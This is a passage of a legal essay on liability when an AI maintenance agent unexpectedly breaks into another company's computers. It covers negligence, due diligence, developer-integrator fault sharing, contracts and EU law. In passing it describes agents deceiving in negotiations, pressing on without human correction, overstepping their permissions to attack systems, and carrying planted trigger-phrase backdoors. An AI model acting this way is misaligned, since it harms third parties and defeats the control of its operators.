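A Canadian legislature could fine the 20-person firm however careful it had been, but could not imprison the founder without at least giving her a chance to prove she had taken care. American judges have no rule as clear-cut as this.

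The due diligence defence requires defendants to prove that they took care. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences* discusses an Ontario Court of Appeal decision that this requirement violates the constitutional presumption of innocence. The Supreme Court of Canada later reversed that decision, but the objection has some force. If a judge thinks the firm is equally likely to have been careful or careless, the firm is guilty. That seems tolerable when the penalty is a moderate fine, especially since the firm holds most of the evidence, but much less tolerable when the founder could go to prison.

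### Software without intentions

Dickson was concerned with human polluters, but Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar standard by starting with software in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company could escape liability under those rules by replacing its staff with software. To prevent this, they want the law to hold the people who design, maintain and use AI to objective standards.

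The law already has two ways of dealing with intentions that are hard to discover or do not exist. It can ascribe an intention, as when it presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences, or it can ignore intentions and measure conduct against that of a reasonable person, as in negligence. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the company behind an AI program would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care of humans, as it does of trustees and other fiduciaries, the company would have to meet that higher standard. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

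They also explain why some rules consider a defendant's state of mind. An American politician who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because otherwise fear of lawsuits would stop people from saying valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so this protection has no purpose when a program produces the libel.

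This is a good argument against letting an integrator say "the agent didn't mean it". It is less convincing about the integrator's own state of mind, because the founder does have liberty and can be frightened out of a useful business. The two examples Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are mostly about money, and in those fields their conclusion fits the ordinary law of negligence fairly well. If a court used the same reasoning to convict the founder of computer intrusion, it would punish her for carelessness, while a human hacker would be guilty only if he had acted deliberately. Hart's defence of excuses would then apply to her in full.

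Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reject the idea that responsibility must always fall on humans merely because AI has no mental states. They point out that the law has always inferred or constructed intentions for practical purposes, and that companies can commit crimes despite having no minds. But they too would attribute the agent's conduct to the people and firms behind it, so the disagreement makes little difference in a claim for damages.

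They differ more clearly on punishment, for which they would still require a guilty mind, assessed at the moment of deployment. In one of their two experiments, agents kept pursuing their goals through a series of failures, changing strategy without human correction. In the other, agents negotiating with one another used deception to get better terms. As such evidence accumulates, they argue, companies will find it harder to deny knowing about the danger. Courts may then increasingly treat deployment in high-risk fields as reckless and reserve negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented.

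But recklessness requires actual awareness, and an experiment's results can be published without the founder learning of them. She may also know that agents are persistent without suspecting that hers can break into computers. The evidence therefore makes it much easier to call her ignorance unreasonable than to show that she was not ignorant.

### What reasonable inquiry would involve

Reasonable care depends on the circumstances, so two integrators using the same model can owe different levels of care. Suppose a bank with 40,000 employees builds an agent on the same open-weight model to investigate failed payments. The agent runs on the bank's own computers but sometimes has to query systems at other banks. The Supreme Court of Canada expects an employer to set up a proper system to prevent the offence and to take reasonable steps to ensure the system works. For an integrator, this would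 probably involve five kinds of work.

Both companies should first read the model's documentation, licence and published test results, since this takes little effort, and keep a note of what they read. They should also check that the downloaded file matches the fingerprint the developer published, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This check takes a few minutes and would expose some planted abilities. A version fine-tuned by a stranger may have no trustworthy fingerprint, and a reasonable firm would want a good reason to use it. The bank can also send the developer written questions, which the developer may answer for a large customer but not a small one.

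Integrators should test the whole agent, with its tools and permissions, and not only the model. Gervais and Nay consider this kind of stress testing feasible. A firm could build a small mock network, give the agent a repair it cannot finish without getting into a locked machine, and see whether it reports the problem or tries to force its way in. A bank would be expected to hire outside specialists and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

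A firm can sometimes calculate how much testing is enough. Take the earlier invented figures, in which each installation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $5 million break-in. With 400 customers, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Suppose a $30,000 intrusion test has only a 1 in 10 chance of revealing the problem, and that fixing it would halve the risk. The test would then prevent an expected $100,000 of harm a year. With ten customers it would prevent only $2,500 a year, and the firm could reasonably skip it. A small firm whose product sells well therefore owes more care than it did at the start, even if the product has not changed.

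Limiting an agent's permissions probably matters more than any test, since a restriction can contain an ability that a test missed. The IT firm can block its agent from every machine that the customer does not own. This takes little effort and would have prevented the break-in, so leaving it out would be very hard to justify. The bank's agent has to contact other banks, so the bank cannot block all outside machines. It can, however, let the agent read certain records without changing them, and require a person to approve anything more.

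An article in Colorado Lawyer (2026) argues that harm becomes more foreseeable as an organisation hands more decisions to an automated system. By that reasoning, a firm that lets its agent work unattended overnight needs stronger restrictions than one whose staff approve each repair.

The bank probably has staff monitoring its systems around the clock, but a firm of 20 does not. The firm could set an automatic alarm for any attempt to contact an unfamiliar machine and have the agent stop until somebody checks the attempt. Ayres and Balkin also include a duty to keep updating systems as new problems appear.

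Finally, both companies need a way to receive reports and act on them. The firm should publish an address for complaints and be able to switch off every copy of the agent. If a stranger writes that the agent has been scanning his computers, a reasonable firm stops the agent until it knows why. The firm should also consider reports about other companies' products. After July 2026, any integrator with an agent that could reach outside networks had good reason to recheck that agent's permissions.

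Being small excuses the firm from hiring outside specialists, but not from taking cheap precautions. It also does not entitle the firm to sell a product it cannot afford to make reasonably safe. If the firm cannot afford to monitor an unattended agent, it can sell one that asks permission before each repair.

### No custom to follow

Courts often judge care by comparing the defendant with others in the same trade, but integrators have been selling agents for only a few years. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI, and courts will probably assemble one from various sources. The founder may therefore not know what reasonable care required until a jury decides her case.

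Custom has never been decisive, though. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly sailed without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. A court could reason similarly about the firm's failure to block outside machines, without knowing what other integrators do. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already influence American courts. Following such a standard is more likely to be evidence of reasonable care than a guarantee of it, because the drafters had few accidents to learn from.

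This answers the objection for cheap and obvious precautions. It helps less in deciding whether an expensive one was required, such as a second round of testing at a firm with 60 customers. Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour for copyright that protects a company if it has taken specified reasonable steps, even if its program sometimes copies. A legislature could do the same for integrators, and the founder would then know in advance what she had to do.

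### Checklists

A safe harbour can become a box-ticking exercise. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance had allowed a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The firm might download a form with a question about whether the system has undergone security testing and tick "yes" because it once checked that the agent installed updates correctly.

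The Canadian test addresses this by requiring the defendant to take reasonable steps to make sure its system works, and a form does not show that it did. But a judge then has to examine what the firm actually did, which brings back the uncertainty that the safe harbour was supposed to remove. If a legislature lists the steps more exactly, they become easier to predict but also easier to perform without thinking. A sensible compromise might be to list a few precautions that an inspector can check, such as network restrictions and logs, and leave the rest to a general duty of care.

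### Judging with hindsight

A jury sees only the one installation in a thousand that went wrong. After a break-in, a danger that few people had considered may look obvious, and the jury may conclude that any sensible firm would have found it. Negligence would then become strict liability in practice, except that the firm would also pay for a long legal argument about its care and be known as careless.

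Defendants will push in the opposite direction. Abungu (2026) expects developers and operators to argue that they could not have imagined the harm, and the obscurity of AI decisions makes this argument plausible. A court can resist both pressures by asking what was known on the day of release and how burdensome a precaution would have been then. A dated note of the risks the founder considered and her reasons for accepting them would be useful evidence, though it would count against her if the reasons were bad.

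Hindsight bias is a bigger problem for fines than for damages. If a jury wrongly decides that a careful firm was careless, the supplier gets compensation that strict liability would have given it anyway. If a court makes the same mistake in a prosecution, it convicts a firm that the due diligence defence is meant to protect.

### The cost of proving care

Proving care costs money even when the defence succeeds. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises that version control, audit trails, notes of human review and incident records can help settle disputes about causation before the parties reach costly discovery, when they must hand over documents. If keeping such records and taking legal advice on them cost $60,000 a year, that would be $3,000 per employee for the 20-person firm and $1.50 per employee for the bank. The rule could therefore favour large integrators over small ones that are just as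 careful.

Some of this cost is unavoidable, but software firms already produce many of these records in their ordinary work, and a judge can expect less paperwork from a small firm than from a bank. Putting the burden on the supplier would also be expensive, because the supplier would have to pay experts to interpret the firm's records. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law can cope with such difficulties through targeted changes, and compares them with medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether a treatment affected the patient's recovery.

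If the firm really was careful, it owes the supplier nothing under negligence, and better evidence would not change that. The supplier's best remaining chance of recovering its $5 million is that the developer knew, or should have known, something the firm could not reasonably have found out.

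## Dividing responsibility between developer and integrator

Some reformers treat an integrator's ignorance mainly as a reason to hold the developer liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, argues in its findings that only developers have real access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that they use contracts to shift liability to companies that can do little to test the models. The bill would therefore treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective.

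The developer may have known no more than the 20-person firm did. In that case, the argument depends on what the developer could have found out and how easily.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Many economists and lawyers would assign a loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The idea is usually traced to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the cheapest cost avoider has to pay for the harm, it will take the precaution whenever doing so costs less than the harm prevented, and nobody else needs to spend money on a worse one.

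*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking at each company's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. This test does not depend on blame, so it is useful for hazards that nobody noticed.

Suppose the model could already break into computers when the firm downloaded it, 1,000 integrators use the same model, and a thorough test of its hacking ability costs the developer $2 million. If every integrator bought the $30,000 intrusion test from the earlier example, they would spend $30 million, much of it repeating one another's work. The developer can clearly discover the ability for less money.

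The developer may not be able to prevent the break-in more cheaply than the integrators. Removing the ability could make the model worse at repairs, whereas blocking an agent from machines the customer doesn't own might cost each integrator $1,000, or $1 million in all. The developer should still bear much of the loss if it didn't test for the ability or kept the result to itself. But the integrator has a weak claim to be excused entirely, because it skipped a cheap precaution that it could have taken without knowing about the ability. If a stranger planted the ability in an altered copy of the model, the original developer could have done very little, while the integrator could have checked the file's fingerprint.

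The integrator could probably have prevented the harm more easily when the danger appeared only after it added tools. It could have left any of them out, and no developer can test every combination. But a developer can test the common ones, and a browser is about the most common addition. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests combining safety tests by the developer with clear operating parameters for the companies that build on the model. A developer might state, for example, that it had tested the model with a browser only under supervision. A firm would then have a good case for blaming the developer if it had stayed within those limits, but hardly any if it had gone beyond them.

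*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar division by layers, in which whoever controls the layer that failed is responsible for the failure. An integrator would not be responsible for layers it cannot control just because it owns the finished system. This works when one layer has plainly failed. But the maintenance agent's break-in needed both the model's skill and the firm's permissions, so each company could blame the other's layer.

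An integrator has the weakest excuse when she removes a safeguard. Suppose the model kept refusing certain repair commands because they looked like attacks, and the firm trained it to stop refusing. The founder might not have known what the refusals were preventing, but she knew that she had removed them, and keeping them would only have interrupted some repairs. She has a better excuse if she fine-tuned the model on ordinary repair logs and accidentally weakened its safeguards, because the developer could have studied that side effect once and warned every integrator.

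The Future of Life Institute's bill is hard on developers. Another company replaces the developer as manufacturer only if it made a "substantial alteration", which must have changed the model's behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and must have caused the harm. The developer has to prove both points. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. People can predictably strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, so its developer might remain the manufacturer even if an integrator removed them deliberately. The integrator would also be liable, as a deployer, and a court could give it most of the blame, though that matters less if the integrator has no money.

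### The model as a component

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in manufacturing for decades. In *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, Mansfield asks whether a corn supplier could be liable if a distillery made whisky from the corn, a bar sold the whisky, and the drinker injured somebody on the way home. American law generally holds a component supplier liable if a defect in the component caused the harm, as when a flawed tyre bursts, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the component into the finished product and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

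A judge applying this to the maintenance agent would first have to decide whether the model was defective. Buyers wanted its skill at finding flaws in software, so the skill alone is a poor candidate for a defect. Its readiness to use that skill on a stranger's system without being told to is a much better candidate. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, holds developers responsible for a model's basic abilities, behavioural tendencies and known ways of failing. The company that deploys the model chooses its instructions, its audience and which safeguards to include, if any. On this division, the developer is responsible for the model's tendency to break in, and the firm is responsible for the open network.

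The second situation depends on how closely the companies worked together. A developer whose engineers spent a month helping the bank build its payments agent took part in the design, while one that published the weights and never heard of the 20-person firm did not. This distinction gives developers a reason to keep their distance from integrators, although working with them is one of the better ways to discover a hazard before an outsider does.

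In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Hilbert counts among four landmark cases, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. The judge let her pursue Google as a component maker, based on her allegations that Google built the underlying model and supplied the computing infrastructure the app needed. The ruling decided only that these allegations would be enough if true. The judge also thought that Google would not have supplied a component if the app had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not rely on this, because the weights it publishes are the component itself rather than just an idea.

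*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the same doctrine for a list of factors that courts should consider:

- how expert each company is compared with the others;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the setting in which the system operates;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks;
- how far each company contributed to the harm.

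The first factor favours the 20-person firm over the bank. Both may be unaware of the same AI capability, but the bank employs people who could have asked the developer better questions.

### Splitting the $5 million

Suppose the developer saw the model write working attacks but left this out of its documentation, and the firm let its agent contact any machine. A jury finds both careless and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the firm. The supplier did nothing wrong. The firm can pay only $500,000.

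Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $1.5 million. The firm owes $3.5 million and pays $500,000, so the supplier is $3 million short.

Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole $5 million from either company. It will choose the developer, which then has a right to reclaim the firm's $3.5 million share (a right of contribution). The developer recovers only $500,000, so it ends up paying $4.5 million.

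A legislature might instead let the supplier sue only the integrator and let the integrator recover from the developer afterwards. This works well for the bank, which can pay $5 million and then reclaim $1.5 million. But a defendant can usually claim contribution only once it has paid more than its own share. The small firm cannot pay even its own share, so the developer pays nothing.

| Rule | Developer pays | Firm pays | Supplier goes without |
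|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alone is liable | $0 | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
| Firm is liable and may recover from the developer afterwards | $0 | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
| Several liability | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Joint and several liability | $4.5 million | $500,000 | $0 |
| Developer alone is liable | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) describes compromises between these rules. Some places apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. The developer would pay $2.5 million at 50% fault and $4.5 million at 51%. Other places divide an insolvent defendant's unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. If the jury had also blamed the customer, assigning 60% of the fault to the firm, 30% to the developer and 10% to the customer, the firm would leave $2.5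 million unpaid. The developer would cover $1.875 million of that and the customer $625,000.

Under joint and several liability, a company with 1% of the fault can end up paying almost all the damages. This is the usual complaint about the rule, and it does seem harsh. But when another liable firm cannot pay its share, someone has to bear the loss, and it is better for that to be a company with a little fault than a supplier with none.

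The more practical objection is that developers may stop dealing with small integrators, much as some chemical companies stopped selling materials to medical implant makers in the 1990s. Developers might also check customers' safeguards or ask for proof of insurance, which would be an improvement. Colorado has chosen to divide fault between developers and deployers for some discrimination claims.

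None of these rules helps the supplier if the claim requires carelessness and the developer was careful, because joint liability applies only to companies that are already liable. The rules also cover only damages, so a company fined for an offence cannot recover part of the fine from a developer that was also at fault.

### What contracts can settle

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that dividing responsibility between the developer and the deployer is mostly a matter for contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. A contract can determine which of them ultimately bears the loss, but it cannot remove the supplier's claim, because the supplier never signed it.

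In practice, contracts tend to protect the vendor. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Of the AI vendors studied, 88% capped their own liability but only 38% capped the customer's. Vendor caps were almost as common in other online software contracts, at 81%. The contracts differed more on warranties, with 17% of the AI contracts guaranteeing that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the others.

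ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes such a clause in the developer Anthropic's terms for access to its models. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits, and total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the 20-person firm had spent $40,000 on access in that time, it could recover at most $40,000 towards the supplier's $5 million.

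An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability, and either the developer or the customer can make one. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's customers are responsible for third parties' claims connected with their use of the service, for instance where a customer has broken Anthropic's usage policies. So if the supplier sued the developer and won, the developer might pass the claim back to the firm. Anthropic also promises to protect customers from copyright claims, but JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that this excludes customers' modifications and combinations with other companies' technology, and making such combinations is an integrator's business.

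The founder did not know that the model could break into computers, though the developer may have, so she could not have known how much an indemnity against break-ins was worth. An economist might reply that the firm accepted these terms in return for a lower price, which would be plausible if both sides had understood the risk. The bank can ask for test results and refuse to sign without them, but a customer spending $40,000 a year usually clicks "accept".

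Even a generous indemnity protects its holder only as far as the company that gave it can pay. The law firm Honigman warns that insurers increasingly limit or exclude cover for AI-related losses, which leaves many indemnities uninsured.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would override much of this. It voids any clause that makes another company indemnify a developer for liability under the bill or that limits claims under it. The firm's right of contribution is one of those claims, so the cap on the developer's liability would probably be void too. Developers would then presumably charge more, including to integrators whose products are harmless.

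Usage terms are more useful as information. The founder can learn something about the model's dangers from a clause that forbids running it unattended. The clause also gives the developer a strong argument if she ignores it, but a much weaker one if the developer knew that most customers ignored it.

A free open-weight model usually comes with a licence but no negotiation and no fee, so a liability cap set at 12 months' payments would be zero. The licence's disclaimer may defeat a claim by the firm. The supplier could still sue the developer, but the developer might be a university group, or a company abroad with no assets that a local court can reach. The Future of Life Institute's bill counts everyone who developed or released the weights as a manufacturer, including the developer of the original model behind a fine-tuned version.

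Whether that is wise depends on which of two facts one finds more important. The developer of a free model earns nothing from the firm that could cover the risk. But it also cannot withdraw the weights once people have copied them, so testing before release is its only chance to protect the supplier.

### Where mock jurors put the blame

In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four written scenarios: scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with kidney problems followed an AI's weight-loss plan, an unpublished manuscript leaked, or an AI deleted a business's data from a shared server. After some training in what counts as legal fault, participants divided 100% of it among the victim, the user, the AI's deployer and the AI system itself.

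Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. Participants did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the manuscript and the lost data, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the deployer had not.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had each originally given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. One moved the AI system's 15% to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

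If a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the AI's share of the blame should have gone entirely to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of that share went to others: the user in 31, the victim in 23 and both in 17. If it is acceptable to scale up everyone's share in proportion, the figure drops to 26 of 95 (27%). Either way, some victims would lose compensation because jurors had first blamed the AI, which cannot pay.

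In the final round, most participants learned about a rule such as joint and several liability and saw a calculator convert their percentages into dollars. Few changed their answers enough to alter who had to pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that jurors would invent fault in a rich defendant to help a victim, and they recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They acknowledge that this rule would not help a victim who had been assigned the AI's share of the blame.

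This is fairly weak evidence about real trials. The participants all had degrees, read short summaries and never deliberated. No control group divided the fault a second time without being told that the AI could not bear it, so part of the shift may be people changing their answers when asked twice. The scenarios also put the victims partly at fault but not the supplier, which would make the supplier harder to blame.

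For integrators, a bigger limit is that the study treats the deployer and the developer as one party, so it cannot show which of them would be assigned the AI's share of responsibility. One participant assigned it to the system's "maker" because they thought a machine's creator should carry the burden. That reasoning would favour the 20-person firm if jurors saw the developer as the maker, but they might see the firm as the maker because its name is on the product.

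### What only the integrator knows

Moving the loss to the developer faces a serious objection. The 20-person firm knew that its agent would work overnight on customers' machines, and which networks it could reach from there. The developer of an open-weight model knew none of this. Wang and colleagues point out that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and that rules aimed at the model leave out the details that make each use risky. They also note that tests of general abilities often predict poorly how a model will perform on a real task. Even a diligent developer that measured its model's hacking skill accurately might not have learned that the model would attack a supplier's system to finish a repair.

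The pressure to refuse too much, as with the chatbot and the medicine doses, would also affect integrators, and careful ones would lose as much as careless ones. Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which would be a poor result for a policy based on developers' greater knowledge.

These are good reasons to hold the firm responsible for the agent's permissions. They are much less persuasive when the developer had not disclosed a test result, because even perfect knowledge of the customer's network would not have told the founder what the test found. Wang and colleagues themselves want regulators to look at the whole chain of risk behind a use.

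If neither company could have discovered the ability, there is no better-informed party to shift the loss to. The cheapest remaining precaution was to restrict what the agent could reach, and only the firm or its customer could have done that. The only argument left for making the developer pay is that it can afford $5 million and the firm cannot.

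## How current law treats the integrator who did not know

Most of the laws that could apply to the 20-person firm were written to address other problems, such as faulty goods or biased hiring software. How far ignorance excuses the founder therefore depends on where her customers are, who was hurt, and whether she faces a claim for damages or a fine. The law is also changing quickly. As of 5 December 2026, Europe's main statute on the subject is four days from taking effect, Colorado's will follow on 1 January, and several American proposals are still drafts.

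### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that first reach the EU market or come into use after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026 and, with few exceptions, may not make it stricter or milder. An agent already on sale stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if the firm replaces the agent's model with a much stronger one in February 2027, the change may be substantial enough to make the agent a new product under the new rules.

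The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its preamble, which helps judges interpret the articles, lists AI systems among the products covered, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Mere information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that the weights are also information because they are a file of numbers. That argument looks weak, since the weights are meant to run on a computer, but no court has yet had to decide it.

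The 20-person firm is a manufacturer under the directive because it develops the agent, and it would be one even if it only put its name on another company's agent. The bank that builds an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component it built into its product, so the firm is liable for a defective model even though another company trained it.

An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless or knew of the danger. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that builds a product able to behave in unexpected ways "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", which comes close to answering the founder directly. She could not avoid liability by warning customers about every conceivable side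 effect either, because warnings do not make a defective product safe.

### Why the supplier still gets nothing

None of this helps the supplier recover its $5 million, because only human beings can claim under the directive and the supplier is a company. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work, data used even partly for work, and pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data.

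Suppose the supplier also runs remote heating controls for 300 homes, and the break-in switches them off during a hard frost, causing pipes to burst. The residents could claim for their ruined floors. One of them could claim for a soaked laptop that she used for both work and family, since only property used exclusively for work is excluded. If the break-in also wiped her online storage, she could claim for her holiday photographs but not for her clients' files.

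If the supplier compensated the residents and took over their claims, it could probably recover that money, because European Union law also allows claims by anyone who acquires an injured person's rights by law or contract. Home insurers will presumably do the same. Claims for the supplier's own lost sales and repair bills would still depend on each country's ordinary liability law, which usually requires proof of fault. The founder's knowledge therefore hardly matters to the claim of the resident with the flooded kitchen, but the company whose computers the founder's agent broke into may have to show that the founder should have known.

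### The state-of-the-art defence

Ignorance excuses a manufacturer from liability only if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The preamble sets the standard at "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew.

This rule depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the firm took reasonable care. Suppose a specialist laboratory could have found the danger with a $2 million test. A court judging negligence would hardly expect a firm of 20 people to buy that test, but the directive would still hold the firm liable. Now suppose the firm never tested anything, and no method anywhere would have revealed the danger. The directive would excuse the firm despite its carelessness, though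 the same firm would fail a Canadian due diligence defence, as noted earlier.

The strength of the defence depends on why the firm did not know. If the developer found the hacking ability and kept quiet, the firm could argue that a secret finding is not accessible knowledge. That argument probably fails for an open-weight model, since outside researchers could have run a similar test on the same weights. It is stronger for a hosted model if the developer ran its tests with safeguards switched off and outsiders never had that access. The firm may have its best case if a stranger planted the ability and hid it behind a secret phrase, and experts testify that no known method reliably finds such triggers. The injured resident could reply that a fingerprint check would have exposed the altered file.

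She also has a reply that works in nearly every version of the case. She could say the defect was that the agent was free to contact strangers' machines, which anyone could have discovered by reading its settings. The limits of capability testing don't matter if a court accepts that description, but they matter a great deal if it describes the defect as an undisclosed skill. The directive does not settle which description is right, so the question will probably be expensive to litigate.

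The firm can also lose this defence after launch. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it software updates, and under the preamble, knowledge that emerges at any point in that period counts. If the firm launches an agent in January 2027 with a danger that nobody can detect, and a university publishes a method in June that reveals it, the firm can hardly say from then on that the defect is undiscoverable. It would also be liable for failing to send an update needed to keep the agent safe, though probably not if a customer declined to install one.

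EU member states may remove the defence. Those that already do without it may keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Others can remove it for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate, but they must wait up to six months while the Commission considers the plan. A government that regards unattended agents as unusually dangerous could therefore remove the defence for them alone. An integrator might then owe damages for a hidden danger in one country but not for the same danger in another.

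### Help with proof

The resident can win without understanding machine learning. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which the preamble says includes documents the firm has to compile for the purpose. If the firm does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes this if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and an agent that attacks a heating network while tracing a printer fault is fairly similar.

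If a case is too technical to prove in the normal way, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its complexity made the case hard to prove. The firm may rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it has to explain a model it did not train.

A founder who switches off logging to avoid awkward evidence would benefit under a knowledge test but may be worse off under the directive. If EU or national law requires a product to be able to log its operation and it cannot, the directive's preamble treats that as a breach of safety rules. A breach of rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred triggers the presumption that the product was defective.

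### When the developer pays as well

If the firm built a defective model into its agent and the model made the agent defective, the firm and the model's developer are jointly and severally liable. The resident can therefore recover full damages from either of them.

The developer can avoid liability in two ways. It can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product, for example from the firm's decision to combine a browser, code execution and an open network. Or it may fall outside the directive because it supplied free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that puts such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the software's maker cannot. A firm that builds on a university's free model therefore bears the whole risk of defects in that model.

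It is harder to say whether the exemption covers commercial laboratories that publish weights for free. Posting software in an open repository does not normally put it on the market, but it does if the posting is part of a commercial activity, and a company may well publish a free model to attract customers for its paid ones. The exemption is also meant for software that anyone may freely run, change and redistribute. Some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what, so their developers might not qualify.

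Contracts matter less here than they do in the United States. A manufacturer cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person, and national law may not cap the amount either. Contracts still matter between the two companies, since an integrator can agree not to reclaim money from a small company that supplied it with defective software. A founder who signs such a waiver for a start-up's model will bear the loss even if the start-up was entirely to blame. She also owes no less when a third party, such as the stranger who planted the ability, contributed to the harm.

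The directive could even apply to the dental practice whose receptionist connected an off-the-shelf agent to the booking system. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where no safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if the maker did not foresee it in its risk assessment and it creates or increases a hazard. Linking two programs as their makers intended would not meet that test, but giving the agent administrator rights over every machine in the building might, whether or not the receptionist realised what she was doing. Even then, the practice would not be liable if it proved that the defect was in a part its change did not affect.

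### Two European laws about duties

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, relies on regulators and fines rather than claims by victims. Its heaviest duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants or helps keep an electricity grid safe. The definition of a provider, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's web page *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. So the 20-person firm is the provider of its agent even though it trained no model.

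A company further down the chain can also become a provider under the Act. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, this happens when a distributor, deployer or other third party puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a water company set the maintenance agent to manage safety controls at a treatment plant, it would probably become the provider. These tests depend on what the company did with the system, so not knowing what the model could do would make no difference.

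The firm's agent is probably not high-risk when used for ordinary IT maintenance. Even for high-risk systems, the duties are not yet binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment, in force since 27 July, that postponed them. Some now begin on 2 December 2027 and others on 2 August 2028. The delay also puts victims at a disadvantage in court, because a judge can presume a defect if a mandatory safety rule was broken, and these rules do not yet apply.

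The Act's duties on developers are more useful to an integrator that wants to know what it is buying. Developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations well. The minimum list in the Act as adopted includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence terms and how to connect the model to other software. It does not mention the results of tests for hacking ability. A developer that left those results out would still have to show that it had met the general requirement, and the founder could reasonably argue that nobody understands a model well without knowing it can break into computers.

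Developers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from this duty to give integrators documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The integrators with the least bargaining power may therefore receive the least information. A bank that pays for a hosted model is entitled to documentation, while a 20-person firm that downloads an open model may get only what the developer chose to post.

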